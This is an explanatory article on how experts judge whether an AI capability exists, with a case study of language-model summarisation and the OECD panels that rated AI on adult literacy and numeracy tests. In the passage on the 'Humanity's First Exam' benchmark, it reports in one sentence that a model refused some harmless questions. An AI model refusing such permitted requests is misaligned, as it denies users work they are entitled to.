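# Asking experts whether an AI capability already exists or is still to come

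## What it means to say an AI capability exists

An AI capability is something that an AI system can do, given a stated task, a standard of success and conditions of use. Governments, companies and research bodies draw up lists of capabilities when they plan spending, write rules or assess risks, and they often give each entry a status label: a short verdict such as "existing" or "near-future". Tests rarely settle the label, since nobody has built a good test for most of the things planners care about. The people who draw up the lists therefore ask experts. The structured collection of such judgements is known as expert elicitation. (Engineers also use "elicitation" for drawing the best performance out of a model, which is a different activity.)

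Experts disagree about what AI can do now, as well as what it will be able to do in the future. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), to which 75 specialists contributed, notes that experts often differ on whether current systems have a given skill at all.

In an invented case, a planner at a Welsh county council must decide whether to sign a five-year contract with a firm of minute-takers. A consultant's list marks "automatic transcription of meetings" as existing and "automatic transcription of bilingual meetings" as near-future. If software can already do the job, the contract wastes money. If software will be able to do it in eighteen months, a shorter contract makes sense. The planner cannot tell from the labels whether either is true.

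### The blanks in a status claim

The statement "this capability exists" leaves out which system can do which task, to what standard, how often, at what cost, with how much human help, and on what date.

The system may be a bare model or a product that developers have built around one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts, can change what the system does, and so can restrictions. For example, the model inside a transcription product may be able to tell voices apart, but the product lacks that capability if the supplier has switched it off for privacy reasons.

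Small changes in the task can matter just as much. The 2026 report cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. "Answers questions about everyday culture" is therefore too broad to list as a capability. In the council's case, the task might be to transcribe the words alone or also to identify each speaker correctly, and the standard might be a usable summary or a record fit for a court.

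Whether a capability exists depends heavily on how often the system must succeed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best systems tested succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person just over two hours, but reached 80% success only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Newer systems can do much longer tasks, but any such figure still needs to be reported with its success rate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) considers the probability P that a model solves a given task within a fixed computing budget, and sets two thresholds, a vanishingly small ε and a higher δ. If P is below ε, the task is out of the model's reach for practical purposes. If P is at least δ, the model has a stable capability. Between the two are tasks that the model sometimes gets right, including by lucky guesses. The mathematics doesn't fix δ, which depends on the purpose. It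 might be 0.95 for writing the minutes of a meeting, while even one success in a thousand attempts may be too many for instructions on making a poison.

Cost and human help are easy to leave out because demonstrations don't show them. Reasoning models do better on hard mathematics and science when they use more computation on each answer, so a result may be possible only with a large enough budget. In a coding study described in the 2026 report, an AI agent wrote working code, but people had to put significant effort into documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. Whether the agent "can write the code" depends on whether it must also do that work.

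Whether a capability exists also depends on the date. The same report lists things that most experts thought general-purpose AI could not do in February 2026. One was solving mathematics problems that require novel insight, and that entry was out of date before the year ended.

### Four things "exists" can mean

Suppose the planner telephones four experts who all know the same facts. In March, a laboratory's unreleased model correctly transcribed a two-hour council meeting in English, with every speaker named. It did the same for seven of ten further recordings. Products on sale get most of the words right but lose track of the speakers when people talk over one another. Nobody has built a system that can transcribe meetings that switch between English and Welsh, though speech engineers expect a small team could build one from existing models in six months for about £200,000.

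| Expert | What the expert takes "exists" to require | English meetings | Bilingual meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech researcher | A real system has done it at least once | Existing | Near-future |
| Procurement officer | The council can buy it this month | Near-future | Near-future |
| Council clerk | It works often enough to serve as the legal record | Near-future | Near-future |
| Software engineer | A team could build it with present techniques | Existing | Existing |

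The speech researcher means that the capability is *demonstrated*: a real system has shown it at least once, in public or in private. The procurement officer means that it is *available* to users. For the clerk the word means *reliable*, which is to say that the system does the task correctly often enough, in ordinary use, for a stated purpose. The engineer means *feasible*: people could build it with present techniques within a stated time and budget, whether or not anyone has. (Some surveys of AI researchers set that time at one year.)

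A capability can be feasible, demonstrated, reliable or available in almost any combination, so these are not stages that it passes through in a fixed order. Bilingual transcription is feasible but nobody has demonstrated it, so the engineer and the researcher give it opposite labels even though they agree about every existing system. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which demonstrated the capability, but it was not available because OpenAI had not released the model. Many products on sale do their advertised task unreliably, and a company may rely every day on an internal tool that no outsider can buy.

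The gap between demonstrated and reliable capabilities deserves the most care, because capabilities usually get onto a list after a striking demonstration. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an assessor who knows a system can complete a task still knows little about how reliably it will do so. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

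One of their measures helps with the clerk's problem. They run each task several times, take the success rate p, compute (2p − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. A task that the system always gets right scores 1, and so does a task that it always gets wrong, because the formula measures consistency, not accuracy. A task that it gets right half the time scores 0. The laboratory's seven successes in ten could therefore go with very different scores. If the model always handles seven of those recordings and always fails on the three noisiest, it scores 1, and the clerk only has to send noisy meetings to a human. If it has a 70% chance on any recording, it scores 0.16, and she must check everything.

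### Why "near-future" needs a horizon

"Near-future" leaves all these things unspecified, and also leaves out a date. The procurement officer might mean by the end of the next budget year, while the clerk might mean within five years. If a bilingual product goes on sale after three years, one of them was wrong, but nobody can tell which from the label alone because neither gave a date.

A usable question about a future capability names an event and a deadline, such as "on sale to councils by December 2028". The event matters as much as the deadline. Suppose an engineer says AI minute-taking is six months away, meaning a first working system. A council can't cancel its human minute-takers on that basis, because it needs a system it can buy.

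### Disagreement about facts and about meaning

Conservation biologists met a similar difficulty. In *A taxonomy and treatment of uncertainty for ecology and conservation biology*, Regan, Colyvan and Burgman (2002) divided uncertainty into two main kinds. Epistemic uncertainty concerns determinate facts, such as how many birds of a species are left. Linguistic uncertainty comes from language, as when two biologists agree on the count but differ over whether the species is "rare". Regan and her colleagues observed that earlier classifications in ecology had dealt almost entirely with epistemic uncertainty.

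Applied to AI, their division separates disagreements about facts, in which experts share a definition but differ on what systems can do, from disagreements about meaning, in which they agree on what systems do but differ on what would count as having the capability. The four experts in the table disagree only about meaning. But if the engineer started to suspect that the laboratory had trained its model on recordings from the same council, so that its training data included those voices, and the researcher doubted it, they would disagree about a fact. Evaluators call this suspected problem data contamination, and the two experts could settle their disagreement by running the model on recordings made last week.

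More testing won't settle the first kind of disagreement, and more careful wording won't settle the second. To tell them apart, one can fill in the blanks, read the full sentence to both people, and ask them again. If they now agree, they had been answering different questions. Real disagreements often mix the two kinds, as in the dispute over whether language models can summarise.

The verbal part of the disagreement has practical consequences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues this about artificial general intelligence, a term with many competing definitions. A system might meet an economic definition and still lack the independent pursuit of goals that worries safety researchers, so each definition implies a different timeline and a different time to act. The council faces the same problem on a smaller scale, since it should stop hiring now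 if it uses the engineer's meaning and sign the contract if it uses the clerk's.

### What counts as having a capability

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* found no widely accepted definition of "capability" in the field of AI. Researchers can observe only what a system produces in a certain context, and they infer its capabilities from many such observations. They may underestimate those capabilities, since users have often found ways to get better work out of a model after its release, for example by telling it to think step by step. The 2026 edition includes a definition in its glossary, covering the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them "in specific conditions", but still reports no widely accepted taxonomy of capabilities.

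Most definitions start from the idea that one result proves little. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's mistaken beliefs because she did not follow the question, and a model may likewise fail because of a prompt's format. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, and treats a single failed item as an observation that still needs a diagnosis.

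Successes can mislead too. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Trying in this sense does not require a mind. Roughly, a system is trying to name the speakers in a meeting transcript if that aim best explains its output. An evaluator can test this by altering the input. If the evaluator swaps two of the voices, the names should swap as well, but renaming the file should change nothing. A program that copied names from the agenda in order might produce a perfect transcript of one orderly meeting, but it would fail this test.

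The account's main attraction is that it rules out luck and memorised answers. It requires only reliable success under some suitable set of conditions, even if no customer will ever have those conditions. On this view, the researcher's single demonstration is not enough, and it doesn't matter whether the procurement officer can find the system on sale. The account helps the clerk less than she might hope, because it sets no numerical threshold for "reliably".

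Scores from a larger test have the same problem. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a score is evidence of capability only given a theory of what being capable means. If two transcription systems each get 80 out of 100 recordings right, classical test theory rates them equal, because it treats an observed score as true ability plus random error. Item response theory estimates each system's hidden ability from the particular recordings it got right, and gives more weight to recordings that separate strong systems from weak ones, so it can rank one system above the other. Jo and Wilson add that both theories were developed for testing people and treat errors as random noise, whereas an AI system's errors often shift systematically with the wording of the question or the settings of the model. They ask evaluators to state which theory they are using, but do not name a correct one.

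### Surveys, panels and the wording of questions

Methods for collecting expert judgements differ in how they handle unfilled blanks. A survey can put the same questions to thousands of people, who answer separately, and the organisers combine the answers by a rule such as a median or a majority vote. But a respondent who finds "exists" ambiguous picks a reading, and the organisers never learn which. If the four experts were surveyed about English meetings, two would answer "existing" and two "near-future". The split would look like deep uncertainty about the technology, even though all four are sure of the facts.

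A panel is a smaller group of people chosen for their knowledge. They judge the same material, usually discuss it, and can often revise their answers. During the discussion, the clerk and the engineer may notice that they mean different things, but a confident member may also persuade the others.

With either method, the wording of the question can affect the answers. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is worded rather than by what it asks. If the clerk approves of a system that transcribes seven meetings in ten correctly, and an hour later rejects one that gets three in ten wrong, the framing has changed her mind, because the two descriptions are equivalent. Adding "without human correction" changes what the question asks by specifying a condition it had left open, so her answer should change.

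## Can language models summarise? Why informed people answer differently

Any current language model can turn a long text into a short one that reads like a summary. Experts still disagree about whether models "can summarise", and much of the disagreement is about what a summary has to do. A summary may read well but omit the main finding or overstate it. A mistake that doesn't matter to a casual reader may harm a patient.

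### Ten specialists against three models

Specialists and language models can be closely matched at summarising research, as a comparison from June 2026 shows. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) asked ten headache specialists in the United States and Canada to answer one clinical question each, in 200 to 300 words with citations. Anthropic's Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 answered the same questions, using software that searched PubMed, a database of medical research, and gave them the relevant abstracts to condense. Each specialist then judged all four answers to five questions that colleagues had written on, without knowing the source of each answer. This produced 50 evaluations, each covering four summaries.

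The specialists identified the human answer in 32 of the 50 responses, or 64%. Guessing would have given 25%, so the human answers had recognisable features. In the other 18 responses, a doctor who specialises in the subject mistook a model's answer for a colleague's. The specialists liked the human answer best in 26 responses and preferred a model's in almost half.

| Average score out of 10 | Specialists | Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
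|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
| Conciseness | 9.52 | 9.52 | 8.76 | 8.48 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

The specialists' lead over Sonnet is small, and it disappears on some of the nine subscales. The specialists lost the fewest points on five subscales, Sonnet on three, including invented content and invented citations, and GPT-4o on one, incomplete statements. None of the four gaps between the specialists and Sonnet was statistically significant, but a study with only ten questions can easily miss a real difference. The gap in usefulness came close to significance (p = 0.057, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time).

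The reviewers' written comments are also most helpful on usefulness. Reviewers valued answers that interpreted the research for a clinician, cited the landmark trials and gave doses, and they marked down text that seemed cut and pasted from its references. The human answer did not always do better on these criteria. One reviewer who correctly identified the expert's answer thought GPT-4o's was perhaps more useful because it gave dosing ranges.

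The study is limited evidence of how well models summarise today, for two reasons. The software fetched only abstracts, so the models could not report details that appear only in the body of a paper, and some of their shortfall may be due to the software. The models are also old, since the team generated the summaries in early 2025 with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which both date from 2024.

### Fluency and coverage

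Claims that models had caught up with people at summarising go back to 2023. That year, according to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), Pu and colleagues found that people preferred models' summaries to human ones, and concluded that conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared models' news summaries with fresh ones by freelance writers, and reviewers judged them broadly comparable. Liu and colleagues suspect that such studies rewarded good prose, because they asked readers for an overall preference without separating style from content.

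To test this, Liu and colleagues ran the best comparison so far on 2026 models. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 summarise material from five collections: Chinese web novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, recorded academic talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages. For each of 1,820 items, three readers compared the five models' summaries with a human one, without knowing which was which. They rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities and then ranked all six.

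GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human writers on coherence. Judged on fluency, language models can summarise, and do it better than the people who wrote the reference versions. On informativeness and faithfulness, the human writers scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than every model. They also ranked above each model overall on 66% to 90% of items. This ranking doesn't quite fit the explanation for the earlier studies, since readers here did not prefer the more fluent text overall. Perhaps rating content separately made them pay more attention to it.

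The team commissioned 120 new human summaries in case the models had seen the earlier ones in training, and the human lead on content grew. Better instructions narrowed the lead only slightly. The human summaries were judged more informative 71% of the time when the models used the standard prompt, and 66% of the time when the models first had to list a document's main claims.

Coverage is harder to check than fluency, because the checker has to decide what belonged in the summary. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, define the salience of a sentence in a patient's notes as the probability that a clinician would include its content in the summary. Using hospital summaries doctors had written for past admissions, they trained a model to estimate this probability. Their detector flags any of the 100 most salient sentences in a new patient's notes that the AI summary does not cover.

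Two doctors reviewed the top-ranked omissions that a detector had flagged in 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. Counting those that at least one doctor confirmed, there were on average 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary. In an earlier review that Lin and colleagues cite, clinicians reading 147 AI chart summaries flagged 46 omissions, about one for every three summaries, and only five invented statements. The tools and patients differed, but part of the gap surely comes from the method, because the detector directed the doctors to specific sentences, while unaided readers have to notice that something is missing. The doctors checked only AI summaries, so we can't tell from the 5.6 figure whether a human doctor would have left out less.

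SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes an extreme case, an experiment by Sim, Eiger and Kohno in which two consumer AI systems summarised short animated clips of a car hitting a pedestrian. Of 20 summaries, 19 left out the collision. This is stronger evidence about how those systems handle video than about how they condense text. The experiment also found that people who had watched the clip and then read an inaccurate summary tended to remember the summary's version, a finding that applies to summaries of any kind.

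### Faithfulness and length

A summary is faithful if its source supports everything in it, but people disagree about what counts as support. Liu and colleagues used four automatic checkers that split a summary into separate claims and look for evidence for each. When the checkers could use both the source and the web, human summaries scored higher than the models' on average. When the checkers could use only the source, all five models beat the human writers on science news. The journalists had added true background that was not in the scientific paper, so it counted as unsupported under the stricter rule. A lawyer might call a summary with that background unfaithful even if an editor considered the background good writing.

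The models' errors were often small and specific. As an illustration, the team asked all five models to write an abstract of the study, and each made at least one mistake. GPT-5.4 named the wrong model as the closest to human writers, and Claude Opus 4.6 counted eight linguistic measures instead of seven. Readers could spot these mistakes only by opening the paper, which a summary is supposed to make unnecessary.

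Models summarise less well relative to humans when the source is longer. Liu's group divided the scientific papers into thirds by length and used the models as judges, with none scoring its own work. The human lead on faithfulness grew from 0.26 points for the shortest papers to 0.57 for the longest, and on informativeness from 0.18 to 0.54. On coherence, the models scored slightly higher for the shortest papers, but humans scored higher for the longest.

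*MMLDSum-LLM* (2026) reports a similar decline on a cruder measure, the overlap in wording between a model's summary and a reference summary. GPT-5's score fell from 0.37 on shorter documents to 0.29 on those approaching 64,000 tokens (word fragments). A much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task scored 0.40 on the longest documents. Overlap in wording is a poor guide to quality, but the result suggests that training could remove some of the difficulty with long documents.

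### Overstatement

A summary can cover the right topics and still claim more than the study does. Suppose a trial found that a drug "reduced pain in 60% of participants". A summary might turn this into "the drug reduces pain", which drops the number and makes a past result a general claim in the present tense, or into "doctors should prescribe the drug", which the trial's researchers never said. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for these shifts in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The older models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, were in use in early 2024. The researchers tested the newer ones, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in March 2025.

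Overall, the odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were about twice those for the original abstract. Claude models showed no significant difference from the originals, while the odds were about nine times higher for ChatGPT-4o and 39 times higher for Llama 3.3. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 stated a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. For full medical articles, the models' odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times those of the experts who write summaries for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors.

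How serious this is depends on one's view of the present tense. Peters and Chin-Yee judged the summaries against the original wording and did not ask whether the evidence justified the broader claims. They accept that such claims are sometimes warranted, and that plain general statements help lay readers. A science journalist could see normal editing in the same summaries where a specialist in clinical trials would see errors.

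The study also doesn't settle how today's models behave, because the newest ones it tested are well over a year old. Two smaller studies from 2026 offer possible reasons why models overstate results. *Generics in science communication* (2026) raises the possibility that models treat sweeping scientific statements as too credible. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) tested one model and found that, in some fields, it interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. If that holds more widely, software that fetches only abstracts, like the software in the headache study, will tend to overstate results however good its model is.

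### Answers about the news

The largest test of everyday products covers a looser kind of summarising, in which an assistant searches for news and condenses what it finds. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran the test with the BBC and reported the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45%.

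Sourcing problems are the biggest component of that figure, which is often cited as proof that AI cannot summarise the news. In 31% of answers, the assistant gave no source or cited one that did not support the claim. Significant inaccuracies appeared in 20% of answers, and missing context in 14%. Results varied greatly by product and by question. Journalists found significant problems in 76% of Gemini's answers and 30% of Perplexity's. Excluding sourcing, they found significant problems in 48% of answers on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, and in 9% of those on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

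The journalists did not rate any human-written answers for comparison, so we can't tell from the study how a hurried reporter would have scored. On the BBC's questions alone, the share of AI answers with significant problems did fall, from 51% in the broadcaster's previous round to 37%.

Later tests are narrower but more favourable. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, describes a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, so a label for "AI news summaries" would have to name the product. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get the facts right and still fail on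 context and judgement.

### Best performance and consistent performance

An average score doesn't show how often a system fails badly. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports an April 2025 test of a language model that worked within a Dutch academic hospital's record system. Eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a doctor and one by the model, without knowing which was which. The median total score was 14 out of 15 for both. But both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and only 85.3% of the model's, and they rejected nine of the model's, about 3%. A manager who looked at the total scores would say that the model can summarise, but a doctor who had to sign the summaries would want to know about the nine that were rejected.

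*Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) found a similar pattern. Accuracy was high and most failures were subtle distortions, but a few were severe.

The clearest measurement of the gap between best and consistent performance comes from a test of other skills. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model tried every question six times. If a model gets c of its n tries right, the chance that at least one of k tries picked at random is right, known as pass@k, is

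pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries from n. The chance that all k are right, written pass^k, is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

A model that gets five out of six tries right has a pass@4 of 100%, because any four of those tries must include a success. Its pass^4 is only 33%, because just 5 of the 15 possible sets of four tries are all successes. Pass@4 measures what the model can do at its best, while pass^4 measures what a user can rely on.

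On the test's strictest measure, a model must succeed on all four tries at each of the four variants in a family, 16 tries in all. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top scorer, got 97.8% of single tries right and 92.4% on the strict measure. Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2% and 63.0%. The gap between them grew from less than seven points to 29, partly because Claude refused to answer some harmless questions. Nearly all the models scored close to 100% when they had to succeed only once in 16 tries.

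The exam does not test summarising, and most of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Its percentages therefore do not apply to summaries, but the same arithmetic does. Suppose one AI summary in a hundred contains a serious error. Someone who reads one summary a day will read about four bad ones a year. A hospital that files 200 a day will add about two bad ones to its records each day. A lawyer who relies on 20 summaries in a single filing has an 18% chance of including at least one bad one, if the errors are independent.

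Kelly and colleagues also found that about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right only on some tries. If the same is true of summaries, running the model twice and comparing the results would expose some errors, but not the ones it makes every time.

### One capability, four labels

The table labels one capability, condensing supplied documents into accurate prose, for four uses. The standard rises with each row because errors become harder to catch or more serious. None of the labels is "near-future" because these studies measure present systems and give no basis for a date. Most of the evidence concerns models that newer ones have replaced, so the lower three labels may understate what current models can do.

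The last row has the weakest support. It is based on summaries of EU legislation, where humans scored 0.45 points higher for informativeness and 0.38 higher for faithfulness. Summarising a statute for the public is easier than summarising the other side's evidence for a judge.

| Use | Label | Evidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reading aid, with the original to hand | Existing | Liu and colleagues: 2026 models write more fluently than people and trail them modestly on content. Lozano and colleagues: specialists scored Sonnet close to their peers. | Proof that readers rarely check the original and act on the errors; for long documents, the label already needs a warning |
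| News digest for the public | Existing with an editor; not shown to be reliable without one | EBU: significant inaccuracies in 20% of answers in mid-2025. Huo: chatbots did better in August 2026, search summaries worse. | A repeat of the EBU test on current products, with journalists' own answers mixed in, that finds no more serious errors in the AI answers |
| Clinical record | Existing as a draft that a doctor checks against the notes; not shown to be reliable unchecked | The Dutch hospital test: equal total scores, but reviewers rejected 3% of AI summaries. Lin and colleagues: 5.6 confirmed omissions per summary. | A blind trial of a current model that counts harmful omissions in doctors' summaries too, and finds no more in the model's |
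| Legal filing | Demonstrated for drafting; reliability unknown | Liu and colleagues: human summaries of EU laws were more informative and more faithful than those of all five models on average. | Tests on real case files in which lawyers check every statement against the source and report the rate of serious errors per filing |

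## The OECD panels that rated AI on adult reading and maths tests

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has twice asked computer scientists whether AI could pass the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC). The test measures how well people aged 16 to 65 read and work with numbers. About 250,000 people in 39 countries and economies took it between 2011 and 2018.

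The experts read each question and judged whether AI could answer it, without running any software. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) explains that it relied on judgement because AI researchers build tests mainly for the problems they are working on, so many skills that matter at work have no test. Every expert looked at the same bar chart or expenses log, which should have left less room for misunderstanding than asking whether AI "can summarise".

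### What the experts had to judge

Eleven computer scientists met for a two-day pilot in May 2016. They judged that AI could answer 55% of the literacy questions, and their ratings put it at about Level 2 on the test's scale, which runs from below Level 1 to Level 5. A person in the middle of a level answers about two-thirds of that level's questions correctly. More than half of adults in OECD countries were at Level 2 or below.

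Six of the eleven experts returned in December 2021, and five new ones joined them. They rated 57 literacy questions and 56 numeracy questions in an online survey open for two weeks. Each expert then received a sheet comparing their ratings with the group's average, and the group met online for four hours to discuss the questions they disagreed on. Afterwards, the experts could change their answers. The numeracy ratings varied widely, so the OECD recruited four specialists in mathematical reasoning by AI, who rated the numeracy questions in September 2022. The numeracy results combine the ratings of all fifteen experts.

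The instructions partly defined what it meant to say that AI "can" answer the test questions. The experts were to consider only current techniques, meaning those that the research literature already covered adequately. They were to imagine a research team with one year and USD 1 million to adapt those techniques to the test. The team would build one system for all the literacy questions and another for all the numeracy questions. The panel was therefore judging what was feasible, even if no one had demonstrated it.

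For each question, the experts chose one of five ratings, spaced 25 points apart from 0% (No) to 100% (Yes) with "Maybe" in the middle, or answered "Don't know". The scale mixed ability with confidence. A rating of 0% meant the expert was quite certain AI could not answer the question, and 25% meant it probably could not. Neither rating measured how often a system would succeed, although an expert could easily have read 25% as one success in four attempts. The scale had no obvious rating for an expert who was certain that a system would answer correctly about half the time. "Maybe" was also ambiguous, because some experts used it as a weak Yes.

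A test for people can also measure something different when AI takes it. One numeracy question asks how many bottles are in a picture of packaged bottles. Most adults find it easy, but the experts gave AI their lowest rating on it because the packaging hides much of each bottle. Computers count easily, so for them the question tests object recognition rather than counting. To separate such problems, the 2021 survey also asked which parts of a task AI could do if it could not do the whole task.

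### How the counting rule changes the result

The OECD labelled each question as possible or impossible for AI, according to what most of the experts thought, and dropped any question without a majority. It then calculated the percentage of the remaining questions that were labelled possible.

The majority view among the experts depends on how their ratings are counted. The OECD used three methods, each first with a simple majority and then with a two-thirds majority. The simplest counts ratings of 75% and 100% as Yes and 0% and 25% as No, and ignores the rest. The second gives less weight to the less certain ratings, so that 75% counts as three-quarters of a Yes and 25% as three-quarters of a No. The third does the same and also counts each Maybe as half a Yes.

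| Questions with a majority | Literacy, simple (of 57) | Literacy, two-thirds (of 57) | Numeracy, simple (of 56) | Numeracy, two-thirds (of 56) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Yes or No | 54 | 48 | 53 | 18 |
| Unsure votes count less | 53 | 30 | 42 | 3 |
| Unsure votes count less, Maybe is half a Yes | 54 | 42 | 48 | 8 |

Weighting experts' answers can make agreement disappear even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose nine experts give usable answers, six of them at 75% and three at 0%. If each expert gets one vote, Yes wins six to three, exactly two-thirds. If each 75% answer adds only three-quarters of a vote but the total stays at nine, Yes has 4.5 out of nine, which is not even a simple majority. The size of the drops in the table suggests that the OECD calculated agreement this way.

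The counting method changed the headline results much less than it changed the number of questions they were based on. By simple majority, the panel judged that AI could answer 80%, 81% or 83% of the literacy questions and 66%, 67% or 73% of the numeracy questions, depending on the method. An average adult would answer 50% of the literacy questions and 57% of the numeracy questions. The average majority was 78% of the votes in literacy but only 62% in numeracy, which is roughly eight votes to five, given about 13 usable votes on each numeracy question. The OECD warns that the numeracy result may be arbitrary, because a single vote often decided whether a question counted as one AI could answer.

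A stricter rule for agreement among experts can raise the estimate of AI's ability. On the hardest literacy questions, AI's success rate was 70% (seven out of ten) under a simple majority and 86% (six out of seven) under a two-thirds majority, because the stricter rule removed three contested questions, two of which had counted against AI. On the hardest numeracy questions, giving less weight to unsure votes lowered the rate from 40% to 25%, but this was a small change in counts, from two out of five questions to one out of four.

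The experts disagreed too sharply about numeracy for any counting rule to resolve. Five of the fifteen gave average ratings between 0% and 20%, and four gave averages between 80% and 100%. (The final chapter of the OECD's report counts five in each group.) Each of the 56 questions received at least one confident Yes and one confident No. A result of about two-thirds therefore matched neither group's opinion.

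Comparison with the pilot gave another reason for doubt. In literacy, the expected success rate rose from 55% in 2016 to 80% in 2021, which fits the arrival of large language models between the two rounds. In numeracy it fell, although there was no reason for AI to have become worse at arithmetic. The OECD calls the decline implausible and suggests that experts may have interpreted the exercise differently in the two rounds or overestimated AI in 2016, when there was little research on such problems. The change in the panel's membership may also have contributed.

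The uncertainty matters to anyone who uses the ratings to plan for changes in employment. About 27% of workers use numeracy every day and have numeracy skills at or below Level 2. The figure rises to 44% if workers at Level 3 are included. The panel put AI close to Level 2 on some questions and close to Level 3 on others, so the number of workers who might be affected depends heavily on thin majorities among the experts.

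### Why the numeracy experts disagreed but had few doubts

The experts gave fewer uncertain answers on numeracy than on literacy, even though they disagreed much more about numeracy. "Maybe" and "Don't know" made up 12% of the numeracy ratings and 20% of the literacy ratings. The share of uncertain answers was therefore a misleading guide to which results to trust.

The likely explanation is that the experts were confident in their answers but had understood the task differently. A "Maybe" answer can record one expert's doubt, but not a difference in interpretation between experts. The discussion of two test questions showed that the experts had interpreted them differently.

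The first, from the literacy test, contains a short newspaper article and two bar charts, each ranking ten countries on a financial indicator. The reader must name two countries whose values fall within a given range. This doesn't require reading the article, only finding the right chart, picking out the bars of the right length and reading off the names. The panel divided evenly on whether AI could do this, even though most members agreed that charts were still difficult for AI.

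The optimists argued that a team could collect many similar charts and train a system on them within the year and the USD 1 million budget. The pessimists replied that no existing system could answer arithmetic questions about text, graphs and images alike, and that building one would take breakthroughs this budget could not fund. Both could be right, because a system that reads this type of chart might be easy to build even if one that handles every format in the test could not yet be built.

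The other question, from the numeracy test, shows a salesperson's log of work trips. To find how much she can claim for the last trip, the solver multiplies the miles by a rate per mile and adds a fixed daily amount. With invented figures, 80 miles at $0.35 a mile plus $40 for the day comes to $68. Again, some experts gave high ratings because they thought a team could adapt an existing question-answering system to tables of this kind. Others accepted that this question might be solvable, but gave low ratings because they doubted that one system could solve it and all the other questions.

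The instructions asked experts to consider one system for each half of the test, so those who judged each question separately applied too easy a standard. Some of the pessimists were too strict, because they had in mind a system that could also solve similar problems outside the test. The survey probably encouraged experts to judge questions separately, since it had them rate one question at a time. These misreadings affected numeracy ratings more than literacy ratings because the numeracy questions were more varied, with more maps, tables and pictures, so the difference in difficulty between solving one and solving all of them was greater.

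Most of this disagreement was about meaning. Both camps accepted that a team could solve the test with a collection of narrow systems, and that general mathematical ability was beyond the technology of the time. But some of the disagreement was about facts. In the literacy discussion, the optimists thought a budget of more than USD 10 million would be enough to master the whole test, while the pessimists did not think money was the obstacle.

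The experts' ratings also varied with the kind of system they imagined. One optimist proposed training a separate program for each type of numeracy question and adding a classifier to send each question to the right program. The panel considered this possible with enough training data, but useless outside the test and likely to fail if the questions changed slightly. An expert who gave middling ratings preferred to engineer separate components for language, images, analogies and problem solving. Several others wanted a single model that learned from text, images and other data together, and they rated AI low because such models were still at an early stage. These models have since become standard.

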